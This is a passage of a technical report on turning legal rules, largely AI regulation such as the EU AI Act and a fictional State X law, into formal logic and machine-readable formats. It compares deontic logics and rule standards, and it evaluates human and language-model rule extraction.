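A coder could write them as follows, with "correct" for supplying the missing text in time:

```
c1: over_threshold  →   large
r1: large, release  ⇒O  publish ⊗ correct
r2: large, release  ⇒O  ¬redact ⊗ correct
r3: secret          ⇒P  redact
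r4: incident        ⇒O  ¬redact

r3 > r2        r4 > r3
```

The atom "secret" means that every passage the developer removed is a trade secret. It is a human-decided term, so a person decides whether it is true. If a developer exceeded the threshold, released a model and published its framework without redactions, the facts are over_threshold, release, publish and ¬redact.

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
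|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | Rule c1 applies |
| 2 | O publish | Rule r1 applies, and no rule supports ¬publish |
| 3 | O ¬redact | Rule r2 applies, and the program discards the only opposing rule, r3, because nothing proves "secret" |
| 4 | No duty to correct | The developer met both duties, so neither chain reaches its second link |

Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Case | Change | What the theory proves | Result |
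|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | O publish, O ¬redact | The developer has met both duties |
| B | From A, replace publish with ¬publish | O publish, O ¬redact, O correct | It failed to publish and must supply the text |
| C | From A, replace ¬redact with redact | O publish, O ¬redact, O correct | It redacted unlawfully and must supply the text |
| D | From C, add secret | O publish, P redact | The redactions are lawful |
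| E | From D, add incident | O publish, O ¬redact, O correct | The redactions are unlawful again |
| F | From E, remove over_threshold | O ¬redact | The redactions are unlawful, but no correction is due |

In case D, r3 defeats r2. The ban on redactions no longer holds, so there is no breach to trigger the second link of r2. In case E, r4 defeats r3 and restores the ban. The duty to correct then comes from r2, because its chain requires only that the ban is in force, under any rule, and has been breached. If the fifth provision had only permitted developers to publish without redactions after an incident, r4 would have been a permission rule and would not have restored the ban. The result would have been the same as in case D.

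Case F shows a possible error. The developer is too small to have to publish a framework, but if it publishes one voluntarily, it is not allowed to redact it, because r4 applies to every developer. State X may have intended this, or its drafters may have left out the word "large". Cristani and colleagues tell coders to decide test cases themselves and compare their answers with the program's. A mismatch like this one would lead them to reread the text.

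The result in this example also depends on how the program treats missing records. Suppose that case B contained neither publish nor ¬publish because nobody had checked the developer's website. Under the 2025 definition, the chain moves on to the duty to correct only if the theory proves that the developer did not publish, so that duty does not arise. Under the 2012 definition, a missing record of publication is enough to trigger it. This may be reasonable if the law requires developers to file their frameworks in a public register, since a missing entry is then evidence that the developer did not publish, but it is riskier if the checker has incomplete data. A coder using the 2025 definition can get the 2012 result for a chosen duty by adding a defeasible rule that presumes non-publication unless "publish" is a fact.

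### Conflicts without a ranking

Suppose that State X also has a security law, under which developers shall redact any passage that would help someone build a weapon:

```
r5: hazard  ⇒O  redact
```

If the fact "hazard" is added to case C, in which the developer redacted its framework, rule r2 forbids the redactions and r5 requires them. If neither law has priority, the program can prove neither O ¬redact nor O redact, because each rule opposes the other's conclusion and no stronger rule defeats either one. The duty to publish is unaffected.

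This lack of a conclusion is useful when the law has not settled which rule prevails. If a coder added r5 > r2, the program would report that the developer had complied with the law. If the coder added r2 > r5, it would report a breach and a duty to supply the missing text. A guess about priority would decide the case, and people reading the program's output might not know that anyone had guessed. Without the ranking, the program can show a lawyer the two rules that need a decision. Once a court or legislature settles their order, the coder adds one line and the program can work out the consequences.

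The program must not present this outcome as an absence of duties. It marks O ¬redact with −∂ both when no rule forbids redactions and when one does but an unranked rule opposes it. The proof record shows which case applies, because condition (1) fails in the first and condition (2) in the second. In the second case, a compliance report based only on the final mark would imply that the developer has no duty to avoid redactions, when in fact nobody has decided which rule prevails.

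Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, argue that a legal reasoner sometimes has to go further. Suppose another State X rule requires any developer permitted to redact its framework to keep a log of the redactions. To decide whether the developer must keep a log, a judge has to determine whether it was permitted to redact, and generally cannot refuse to rule. Governatori and Mullins consider treating both acts as permitted, treating neither as permitted, or leaving a gap. They favour treating both as permitted, because treating neither that way would make everything the developer could do illegal, and a gap would leave the judge without an answer.

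This is a good argument about adjudication, but a compliance program does not have to decide the case. It can report that the duty to keep a log depends on an unsettled conflict. If it treats redaction as permitted, it should record a weak permission rather than a strong one, because a strong permission would mean that State X had expressly authorised the redactions.

### Three rival approaches

Input/output logic stores each norm as a pair, such as (release, publish), in which the second item becomes due when the first is true. It takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. In Ann's case the pairs are (always, k), (k, ¬a) and (¬k, a), and the input is ¬k. One version of the logic uses the largest sets of norms whose output is compatible with the input. It drops (always, k), because k is incompatible with ¬k, and produces only a, the duty to apologise. This avoids the paradox,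 but the output doesn't show that Ann broke her promise, so a checker would need another calculation to report the breach. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) describes input/output logics as well suited to conditional and defeasible norms, but their proof systems as still at a fairly early stage.

Answer set programming has much more mature software than defeasible deontic logic. A programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy them all. This suits questions with several acceptable answers. If a law lets developers either publish a framework or file it with a regulator, a solver can list each way of complying. But the basic language has no built-in way to represent obligations or permissions. Batsakis and colleagues compared answer set programming with defeasible logic and formal argumentation, which weighs arguments against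 counterarguments. When they encoded a product-evaluation licence, they had to put the duties into the names of atoms, such as "obl_publish", in the answer set and argumentation versions. Even so, in all three versions, a licensee who had published an evaluation without approval could keep using the product but had to remove the publication.

In another test, the three approaches handled a conflict differently. Two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflicted on whether a defendant was responsible, and the law presumed innocence and gave innocent defendants compensation. The answer set solver found a contradiction and returned no result. The argumentation tool returned only the original evidence. The defeasible logic program left responsibility undecided but concluded that the defendant was not guilty and was entitled to compensation. It reached these conclusions because its default setting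 keeps an unresolved conflict from carrying over to later conclusions. With the other setting, it concluded nothing. Lawyers should therefore choose between the settings, since the choice determines who is disadvantaged by uncertainty. For a checker with hundreds of AI rules, losing every result because of one conflict would be a serious weakness.

Speed mattered less in these tests, because each tool took no more than about 0.3 seconds on the largest example, a set of US drug-reporting regulations that came to 96 rules in the answer set version. In theory, though, the version of answer set programming tested can need far more time in the worst case than defeasible logic, which needs time proportional to the size of the rule set.

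Researchers have also adapted answer set programming to norms. Hatschka and colleagues encode norms as "weak constraints", which a solution may violate at a penalty, so a conflict between norms need not rule out every solution. Cabalar and Moar built deolingo, an extension that adds obligations and both explicit and implicit permissions. In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) runs defeasible deontic logic on an answer set solver, so coders do not have to choose between the two approaches.

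Higher-order logic, which the University of Bamberg's work on the AI Act uses, is the most flexible of the three because researchers can use it to test the same legal rules under different logics. Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, did this with a duty to make high-risk AI systems compliant and a duty to inform the authorities when they are not. Under standard deontic logic, the proof tools derived a contradiction, and from it a duty on the AI system to "kill everyone". When she switched to dyadic deontic logic with the same legal rules, the contradiction disappeared. Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning*, argue for this flexibility because no single logic has become standard for norms and writing an efficient proof program for each would take too much work.

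Higher-order logic can also describe relationships between actors more naturally. Lawniczak encoded an article under which a national authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about changes to its notifications of bodies that assess AI systems. The tools derived all five conclusions she tested. In the version of defeasible deontic logic defined above, a coder would need a separate atom for each combination of authority, body and recipient.

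Exceptions are harder in the Bamberg encoding. Lawniczak based her rules on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned police from using live biometric identification in public spaces except where strictly necessary for certain purposes. For each purpose, she added a condition to the ban that the use was not strictly necessary, and she wrote another rule for the permitted uses. Her tests gave the right results, but the method requires coders to list every exception. With defeasible rules, a later exception would need only a new rule ranked above the ban.

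The other drawback is unreliability. Higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question in it, although programs can handle simpler parts that cover many practical questions. In Lawniczak's more flexible encoding of actors, the counterexample tool ran out of time on duties arising from breach and failed to refute some false claims. A developer could therefore be left without a compliance result. Governatori and colleagues' algorithm for defeasible deontic logic always finishes, in time proportional to the size of the theory, so it is the better choice for routine checks.

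## Formats and vocabularies for exchanging rules

A rule such as "incident ⇒O ¬redact" does not record which statute it encodes, which developers that statute binds or when the statute took effect. A single team can keep these details in its notes, but a regulator or another company that receives the rule needs them in the file. Standards bodies and researchers have developed several formats that record different layers of this information.

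| Format | What it records | What it could record about section 4(1) of the State X Act |
|---|---|---|
| Akoma Ntoso | The parts, dates and versions of a text | This sentence is section 4(1), in the version of January 1, 2027 |
| LegalRuleML | Norms and their legal context | Large developers have an obligation to publish, and an agreed delay overrides it |
| ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language) | Permissions, prohibitions and duties concerning digital assets | The framework is an asset, and the developer has a duty to publish it |
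| DPV (Data Privacy Vocabulary) | Terms for the use of personal data, such as purposes and legal bases | Nothing, unless the framework contains personal data |
| LKIF-Core (the core of the Legal Knowledge Interchange Format) | General legal concepts, such as norms, acts and roles | The regulator is a role, and publishing is an act |

Akoma Ntoso, which covers legislation, debates and judgments, became an official standard in August 2018, according to OASIS (2018), the industry body that maintains it. OASIS had already announced a system of identifiers for it in *Committee Specifications for Akoma Ntoso v1.0 and Akoma Ntoso Naming Convention v1.0* (2017). OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) quotes one of these identifiers, `/au/2012-05-30/C628:2012/eng@/main#sec2.2`, which gives the country, date, document number, language and section, so a rule in another file can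 point to that exact section of an Australian code.

The last three formats in the table are mainly ontologies, vocabularies that define types of things and the relations between them. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues, 2025) traces ODRL to the licensing of digital content and describes LKIF-Core as a conceptual scheme that its designers did not intend for checking compliance. LegalRuleML has no legal vocabulary of its own, but its rules can refer to terms in an outside one. The word "release" can therefore have different meanings in two valid LegalRuleML files.

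### Legal context in LegalRuleML

LegalRuleML's rule types match those of defeasible deontic logic, and Guido Governatori, who helped develop that logic, co-chaired the committee that wrote the standard. The files are long and hard to read because they use XML, a format that puts tags around every item. One example in the specification encodes section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which bans credit activities without a licence. Most of it can be written in readable form as follows:

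```
Source      National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, section 29
            (linked to ps1, ps2 and pen1)

ps1         x is a person      ⇒  x is forbidden to engage in credit activity
ps2         x holds a licence  ⇒  x is permitted to engage in credit activity
Strength    ps1 is defeasible
Override    ps2 over ps1

pen1        x must pay 2,000 penalty units
rep1        pen1 applies if x violates ps1
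```

"Override" is LegalRuleML's term for the superiority relation. Its source links let a lawyer compare each rule with the original text, which alone has legal force. They can also connect a single word of a provision to a single atom of a rule.

A comparison of this kind reveals two errors in the specification's own example, which follows the format correctly but misstates the law. The Act requires a licence that authorises the particular activity, but ps2 accepts any licence. The Act also sets a criminal penalty of 200 penalty units, two years in prison, or both. The specification encodes these options as a reparation chain. Read literally, this means that an offender goes to prison only for failing to pay the fine, whereas the Act allows prison from the start.

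Other fields record authority and jurisdiction. The authority is the person or body with the power to create, endorse or enforce the norm. The jurisdiction is the area or subject matter to which the norm applies, such as Scotland within the United Kingdom. A separate field records who encoded the rule. In a database of frontier AI rules, a statutory duty and a promise in a company framework could look alike without the authority field, which would list a legislature for the duty and the company for the promise.

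The "alternatives" element stores competing interpretations of the same provision. The specification illustrates it with an Italian case about a benefit for freelancers. The law set the benefit at 80% of five-twelfths of the income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. But Italians reported each year's income the following year, so no income was both earned and reported in the same year, and a literal encoding would never have awarded anyone a benefit.

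The freelancer argued that the year meant when the income was earned, and the employer argued that it meant when the income was reported. For an application in 1998, the freelancer's reading would use income from 1996 and the employer's would use income from 1995. The payment is 80% of five-twelfths of that income, or one third, so someone who earned 24 million lire in 1996 and 18 million in 1995 would receive 8 million under the freelancer's reading and 6 million under the employer's. The judge chose the freelancer's reading.

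In LegalRuleML, a coder can store all three readings, including the literal one, as mutually exclusive alternatives. A further entry selects one and can record who chose it and for which jurisdiction. Before the judgment, a program could have calculated both amounts and shown that the result depended on an open question. The same approach could help protect discretion, because a coder can encode a disputed phrase without settling its meaning.

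### Isomorphism

People who encode law try to make the formal rules keep the structure of the source text, a principle called isomorphism. Ideally, each section has its own group of rules. A lawyer can then check the encoding section by section, and when a legislature amends a section, the coder knows which rules to revise.

LegalRuleML lets a coder write a penalty once and link it to each duty it applies to. This helps when, for example, one section of a statute sets a single penalty for breaches of 20 others. If the amount changed, the coder would make one edit. Had they added the penalty to the end of 20 reparation chains, they would have to edit all 20.

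Rules and legal provisions do not always match one to one. Whether a company must make its hiring software comply with the EU AI Act depends on one provision that creates the duty, others that classify hiring systems as high-risk, and another that sets the starting date. One sentence can also contain several rules. LegalRuleML therefore lets coders link one rule to many provisions and one provision to many rules.

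### Dates, versions and the AI Act's postponement

LegalRuleML has separate entries for when a norm enters into force, when it takes effect and when it applies. These dates can differ by years. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

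A database therefore needs two versions of the duty to make a hiring system comply:

| Version | Text in force | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 1, 2024 to July 26, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| 2 | From July 27, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

Version 1 never applied, because the amendment replaced it before its starting date. A checker that had kept only version 1 would have wrongly reported breaches from August 2, 2026. Overwriting version 1 with version 2 would have prevented that error but erased the date companies were working towards in the spring of 2026. A court might need that date to interpret a contract from May 2026 that promised compliance "when the AI Act requires it".

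LegalRuleML lets many rules share one set of dates. A coder who had linked every duty for listed high-risk systems to a shared date could have recorded the postponement once, instead of having to find and change the date in each rule.

Penalties also need dates, because they can change while the basic prohibition stays the same. The United States, for example, has raised the minimum statutory damages for copyright infringement from $250 to $500 and then to $750. The specification's example links one prohibition to several dated penalties, so that a program can choose the right one for the date of the infringement. Deadlines within a norm, such as the two weeks for notifying the Commission about a powerful model, belong in the rule itself rather than in these entries, which record the norm's own dates.

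### What a reasoner loses

Before a LegalRuleML file can be used to check compliance, someone has to translate it for a reasoner, a program that applies rules to facts. Most reasoners cannot represent much of the file's legal context.

Lam and Hashmi translated an Australian consumer protection code for telecommunications, with 84 norms and 10 overrides, into defeasible logic for a reasoner called SPINdle. They then converted the result back into LegalRuleML. The process preserved the rules and penalties but lost the markers for compliance and violation, as well as the metadata, which in LegalRuleML includes sources, dates, jurisdictions and authorities.

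Because the translation drops dates, a developer must select the rules in force on the relevant day before translating. Otherwise the reasoner could apply both versions of the high-risk duty, or the wrong one. Sources are easier to restore because each rule keeps its name in the translation, and a program can look it up in the original file.

The translation can also change what a rule means. In LegalRuleML, one rule can have the violation of another rule as a condition. Under Lam and Hashmi's definitions, the other rule counts as violated if the program cannot prove its conditions. Suppose State X required a developer to file a report if it violated its duty to publish a framework. A developer too small to have that duty would count as having violated it, and would have to file the report. Lam and Hashmi themselves found another problem. A rule whose only conclusion is a violation marker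 has no conclusion after translation. Their tests measured time and memory, not whether the translated rules gave the right legal answers.

Steen and Fuenmayor lost more information when they translated a small part of LegalRuleML for general theorem provers, which search for mathematical proofs. They kept source references as notes that the provers ignore, but left out reparation chains, rule strengths and exceptions. In the earlier State X example, the permission to redact trade secrets would lose its priority over the ban on redactions. Under standard deontic logic, the two rules would then contradict each other whenever a large developer redacted a trade secret, and the prover could derive any conclusion.

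LegalRuleML also does not prescribe a logic, so two recipients of the same file can reach different conclusions. A coder can link an obligation to an outside definition of its meaning, but Steen and Fuenmayor's tool does not yet use this link to choose a logic, so the user has to specify one.

LegalRuleML has had limited adoption outside specialised reasoning systems, according to Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues. Before it became a standard, its committee received four statements of use, according to an OASIS ballot notice, and three came from institutions where the standard's editors worked. Two recent designs use simpler formats that fit more easily into ordinary software.

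### DAOnt and the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives people and companies rights to data from their connected products, such as smartwatches and industrial robots. DAOnt, an ontology for this law, reuses terms from LKIF-Core, ODRL and DPV and covers the concepts of 18 articles. Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues turned provisions from three of those articles into automatic checks. The provisions are a manufacturer's duty to give users their data, a company's permission to withhold trade secrets, and a ban on public bodies using data they receive to develop competing products.

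The checks are database queries, not validation rules in SHACL, a language for testing whether data has a required form. In one test case, a user requests the data from his smartwatch and the manufacturer does nothing. The query returns any manufacturer that has received a data request from a user but has no recorded act of providing data. A missing record counts as a breach, so the result is only as reliable as the records.

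The published query has a more serious weakness, because it accepts any record of the manufacturer providing data, even if Charlie's data never went to Charlie. If the company had ignored Charlie but sent another customer her data, the query would report no breach. The query also leaves out time, although the article requires access "without undue delay". Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues leave people or language models to judge whether a delay is undue or whether two products compete.

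DAOnt's designers tested it on only six invented contracts, which cover a compliant and a non-compliant case for each provision. The program classified them correctly within milliseconds. This shows that the queries run and can separate simple cases that the designers had in mind, but not that they would find breaches in real records. DAOnt also has no automatic versioning, so someone must update the database by hand when a contract changes.

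### Policy Cards for AI agents

A Policy Card is a file of rules for one AI agent in one setting, such as a bank's payment assistant. The agent, or software that controls its access to other systems, checks the card before the agent acts. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), a paper for the company Symbiotic Dynamics, proposed the format. Each rule names an actor, an action, an object and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or escalates the decision to a person. A card can also contain duties, temporary exceptions with a named approver, and a list of events that the agent must log.

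In the banking example, the agent may pay up to £2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the recipient is not new, and a few other conditions hold. It must escalate if the score is higher or the customer's location does not match the records. It must refuse if the customer failed the identity check or the payment matches a sanctions list.

These rules leave some cases unclear. A £500 payment to a known recipient, with a low risk score but a location mismatch, matches both the "allow" rule and the "escalate" rule. A £2,500 payment to the same recipient with no warning signs matches none of the three rules. Mavračić prints only a selection of the card's rules, so others may cover the second case. But the validator, the program that checks new cards, would not find such gaps or overlaps. It checks things such as whether required sections are present,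 whether each effect is one of the three allowed words, and whether a card's end date comes before its start date.

The evidence for Policy Cards is limited. Mavračić wrote example cards for banking, medical triage and military planning, and they passed the validator, but he reports no measurements of whether agents obeyed them. He also leaves defining the rules' formal meaning and translating them into established policy languages to future work.

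Policy Cards handle their own versions well, since every card has a version number and a creation date, and people can compare two versions line by line. The cards are weaker at tracking changes in the law. Each card contains crosswalk codes that link its sections to outside instruments. For example, "EUAA-Art72" points to Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The code does not include a date or version of the Act, so it stayed the same when the EU postponed the high-risk duties, and a program could not tell from it whether the duty had begun to apply.

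## From legal text to rules by people and by language models

Formats such as LegalRuleML store rules, but the legal text first has to be turned into rules. Until recently people always did this, usually lawyers with some training in logic. Experiments with such coders show how much careful people can differ in how they encode the same provision, which matters when judging the rules that language models write.

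### Three coders and one statute

In late 2020, an Australian research team asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the country's Copyright Act 1968 in defeasible deontic logic. The assistants already knew each other from a larger coding project. In the first week they encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, which cover fair dealing for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Each had up to seven and a half hours and was not allowed to talk to the others.

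At the start of the second week, the three met for two hours and agreed on a shared file of atoms. They then worked alone again, this time on three sections about what copyright is, which works it protects and what infringes it. They could consult the shared file but not change it.

A program then compared each pair of coders. It counted the atoms whose text matched and divided that count by the average number of atoms the two had written. If one coder wrote 40 atoms and the other 60, and five matched, the similarity was 5/50, or 10%. The program compared the coders' rules in a similar way.

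| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The best-known result is that the similarity of the coders' atoms rose from 4.27% to 57.64%. The similarity of the rules themselves barely changed. The meeting was also almost certain to make the atoms more similar, because all three coders left it with the same list of names.

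"Cleaning" means that the team standardised capital letters and tenses, removed words such as "the", and repaired rules that the software could not run. Cleaning alone raised the similarity of the first week's atoms to almost 40%, which means much of the original disagreement was only about how to write a name. The similarity of the rules, however, stayed below 40% even after both the meeting and the cleaning.

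The two weeks are not directly comparable either. The team changed the provisions so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text, but the second set may have been easier for different coders to encode in the same way. With only three coders, the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much the meeting helped. Agreeing on atoms first is still sensible, because it takes little effort and nobody can combine rules that use different names for the same thing.

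Some of the remaining differences were harmless. The software accepts "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and a text comparison treats these as different. Other differences only look harmless. One provision concerns the right to rent out a literary work reproduced in a sound recording, and excludes computer programs. One coder put the exclusion inside the rule, while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a ranking. In simplified form:

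```
Coder 1    r:  literary_work, ¬computer_program  ⇒   rental_right

Coder 2    g:  literary_work                     ⇒   rental_right
           e:  computer_program                  ⇒  ¬rental_right
           e > g
```

The team considered both versions technically sound. The two give the same result if the facts include whether the work is a computer program, but they can differ when the record is incomplete. If the only fact is "literary_work", Coder 2's version proves the right and Coder 1's does not, because the logic requires proof of a negative condition like any other.

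The coders also divided the text differently. One used a single atom for "research or study", while another used one for each word. An Australian court has considered the two words separately, and a single atom cannot record that an activity was study but not research. The same section of the Act lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider. One of the three coders wrote these as plain atoms, which removed the duty to consider them.

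Similarity is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. If all three coders had merged "research" and "study", their rules would have been more similar but worse. The team also had no agreed correct version to compare the rules with, because in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means.

Several difficulties remained that neither the meeting nor the cleaning could remove:

| Difficulty | Example | What a coder can do |
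|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | "sufficient acknowledgment of the work" | Mark the atom for a person to decide |
| Unclear references | "the first-mentioned work" | Work backwards through the section to find which work it is |
| Open lists | Matters to consider "include the following" | Mark the list as incomplete, so that the rule does not exclude other matters |
| Links to other texts | Definitions elsewhere in the Act, and court decisions | Map the links before coding |
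| Undecided facts | Whether a particular news report acknowledged its source sufficiently | Leave the question open until a case arises |

The coders marked vague atoms with an asterisk in the description. The asterisk shows human readers that they need to interpret the term, but it does not control who may supply the answer. A true human-decided term would also need a field naming the person or body authorized to supply it.

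Frontier AI rules are also difficult because they combine legislation with guidance. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which three legally trained coders encoded an Australian law on the design and sale of financial products, together with the regulator's guide to it. The law requires companies to state which consumers a product is for. It relies largely on broad principles, and in places its plain wording did not give one definite answer.

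The coders then had to decide whether to look for the reading that best fits the rest of the law or the one that best serves the policy behind it. The guide explains how the regulator reads the law, but a court may read it differently. A coder who writes the regulator's reading into the rule hides this possibility. It is safer to encode the guide separately and link it to the statute, as LegalRuleML allows. Burdon and colleagues cite an analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision, all because of unclear syntax.

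### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can disagree even when the law contains no vague words. A speed limit is a number, which a program can easily compare with a car's speed. Researchers from the US military academy at West Point and Samford University in Alabama asked 52 programmers to automate this comparison.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes the experiment, in which programmers received speed data recorded by a sensor in a car during an hour-long commute. Each programmer independently wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) later estimated that a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip.

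The programmers differed mainly over what to count as an offence. If a car stays above the limit for two minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, the speed limit alone does not determine whether the driver has committed one offence or 120. They also had to decide whether to ignore small excesses, as police officers often do. This mattered because the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to it.

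Part of the spread probably came from the instructions. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to apply "the letter of the law", while others worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The overall range therefore does not show how much programmers with identical instructions would differ. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption for herself.

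Counting violations is also a problem under AI laws. Illinois, for example, sets a higher maximum penalty for later violations than for the first. The coder of a program that estimates penalties therefore has to determine whether a developer that leaves its framework unpublished for 30 days has committed one violation or 30. If the statute does not settle this, the coder should write the assumption as a separate rule so that a lawyer can find it and object. In the speeding programs, such assumptions were part of the code that counted the readings.

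### How long coding takes

Cristani and colleagues measured how long it takes to encode law by hand. They trained about 30 people in defeasible deontic logic and chose the 14 who did well in trial tasks, including both lawyers and non-lawyers. Each encoded seven Italian legal texts of between 673 and 2,344 characters. They took about four seconds per character on average, or two hours for a standard page of 1,800 characters. A page would take 54 minutes at the fastest rate and just under three hours at the slowest. People who rated their own expertise highly were only slightly faster.

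The coders also encoded short cases, and a second group ran these through the software. The error rate was 6% on average, and corrections were quick. Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable, but the test conditions were favourable. The 14 coders had already passed a selection process, and they corrected one another's work before the test. The same group encoded the laws and the cases, and Cristani and colleagues expect more errors when separate teams do these tasks.

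A low error rate also does not mean the participants agreed about the law. In one case, a man poisons the brother who has abused him for years. One participant argued that the abuse counted as provocation, a mitigating circumstance that applies to crimes in general. The encoded article covered only homicide and its two aggravating circumstances, so a program limited to those rules could not have accounted for provocation.

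Cristani and colleagues used their results to estimate the work needed for the whole Italian Criminal Code, which has about 436,000 characters. Encoding the text would take 485 hours. Finding test cases, encoding them and running the tests would bring the total to 2,813 hours, or almost two years of work for one person. By this rough estimate, writing the rules is less than a fifth of the work. A language model that wrote them instantly would still leave most of the work to be done, unless it could also help with the testing.

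### A language-model pipeline step by step

Cristani and colleagues described earlier attempts at automatic translation as "quite disappointing so far". Later that year, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, published Policy-to-Tests, a pipeline that uses language models to extract rules from policy documents. Their sources were as mixed as those of frontier AI policy. They used Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems; the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST; the US HIPAA privacy rule, which protects health data; and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI.

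Section 4(1) of the imaginary State X Act can show how the pipeline works: "A large developer shall publish its safety framework before it releases a new model, unless the Office agrees to a delay."

**Finding clauses.** The pipeline first divides the document into passages. Whole paragraphs worked best, because single sentences often lacked qualifications stated in the next one, while overlapping passages led the model to repeat rules. An optional filter then looks for signs of a duty, such as "shall", exceptions, deadlines and names of actors. Section 4(1) would pass because it contains "shall" and "unless". But the filter gives definitions little weight, so it might drop the section that defines "large developer". A checker would then have the duty without the constitutive rule that determines to whom it applies.

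**Filling a fixed schema.** A language model turns each clause into one or more records with the same fields. For section 4(1), the main fields might look like this:

```
Source         State X Act, section 4(1)
Actor          large developer
Hazard         the public cannot see how the developer manages risks
Condition      the developer is releasing a new model
Exception      the Office has agreed to a delay
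Requirement    publish the safety framework before release
```

The hazard, condition, exception and requirement are ordinary English phrases, so another program cannot yet reason with them. The record also has no separate field for whether the rule requires, recommends or permits something. Datla and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline can blur the distinction between "may", "should" and "shall". A company's statement that it "expects to" publish its framework could therefore produce almost the same record as section 4(1).

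**Judging and repairing.** A language model acting as a judge checks for problems such as a missing hazard, an empty actor field or an exception that conflicts with the requirement. If it finds one, another call to a model makes the smallest edit that would fix it. For section 4(1), the judge might flag that the first model left out the agreed delay.

An optional step checks the rules for contradictions by turning them into logical constraints and giving them to a solver, which looks for situations where one rule requires something that another forbids. This works only if both rules use the same term for it. If one rule contains "publish the framework" and another contains "do not disclose the safety policy", the solver will not find the conflict unless an earlier step has matched the two phrases. Another optional check is to reword the original clause slightly and see whether the extracted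 rule changes when it should.

**Removing duplicates.** The pipeline merges records that are identical or similar in meaning. Datla and colleagues give an example from Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which covers using sensitive personal data to detect bias. One extracted rule requires providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough. Another requires them to state the reasons in their records of data processing. The pipeline merged the two because they seemed to express one obligation.

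This merger removes a duty. A provider could verify and document in a technical report that other data would not work, but write nothing about it in its records of data processing. It would satisfy the first rule and break the second. The two rules have the same purpose, but a checker must include both. A safer program would link similar rules and let a person decide whether they are the same rule.

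**Tagging testability.** Finally, a language model decides whether compliance with each rule can be checked objectively. It also suggests where to find the evidence, such as logs, configuration files or the AI system's outputs. If outputs are enough, another step generates example prompts, some harmless and some designed to provoke a violation. Section 4(1) would probably count as testable, because a program can compare the dates of publication and release. The Office would have to confirm whether it had agreed to a delay.

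### How good the extracted rules are

Two people independently extracted rules from a sample of passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues then evaluated the pipeline by comparing its output with these rules.

| Document | Rules after merging | Testable | Human-identified clauses found | Similarity of fields (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 55% | 0.24 |
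| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 71% | 0.26 |
| HIPAA privacy rule | 77 | 85.7% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 75% | 0.30 |

The HIPAA rule that forbids the use of genetic information in insurance underwriting is much easier to test than Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can look for genetic information in a specific decision. Article 14 requires human oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks" of the system, and nobody can test this without first judging how serious the risks are and how much oversight they call for.

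The pipeline found 31 HIPAA rules that could be tested from a system's inputs and outputs, but none in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Asking a chatbot difficult questions would therefore not be enough to check the 17 AI Act rules that the pipeline classed as testable, which would require other evidence, such as logs, data or documents.

However, these percentages are based on labels assigned by a language model. Datla and colleagues report an accuracy score for the labels, but in all four documents the score and its margin of error are identical to those for the share of clauses found. The score may therefore measure only whether the pipeline found a clause, not whether it labelled the clause correctly. The human reviewers agreed fairly well on testability, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between the AI Act and HIPAA is probably real, but the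 exact figures are uncertain.

The pipeline was fairly good at finding clauses in most of the documents, with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.84. F1 combines the share of reported clauses that are correct with the share of correct clauses that are reported, and has a maximum of 1. But the AI Act score of 0.79 does not fit the table. If the pipeline found only 55% of the clauses, its F1 could not be higher than 0.71, even if everything it reported was correct.

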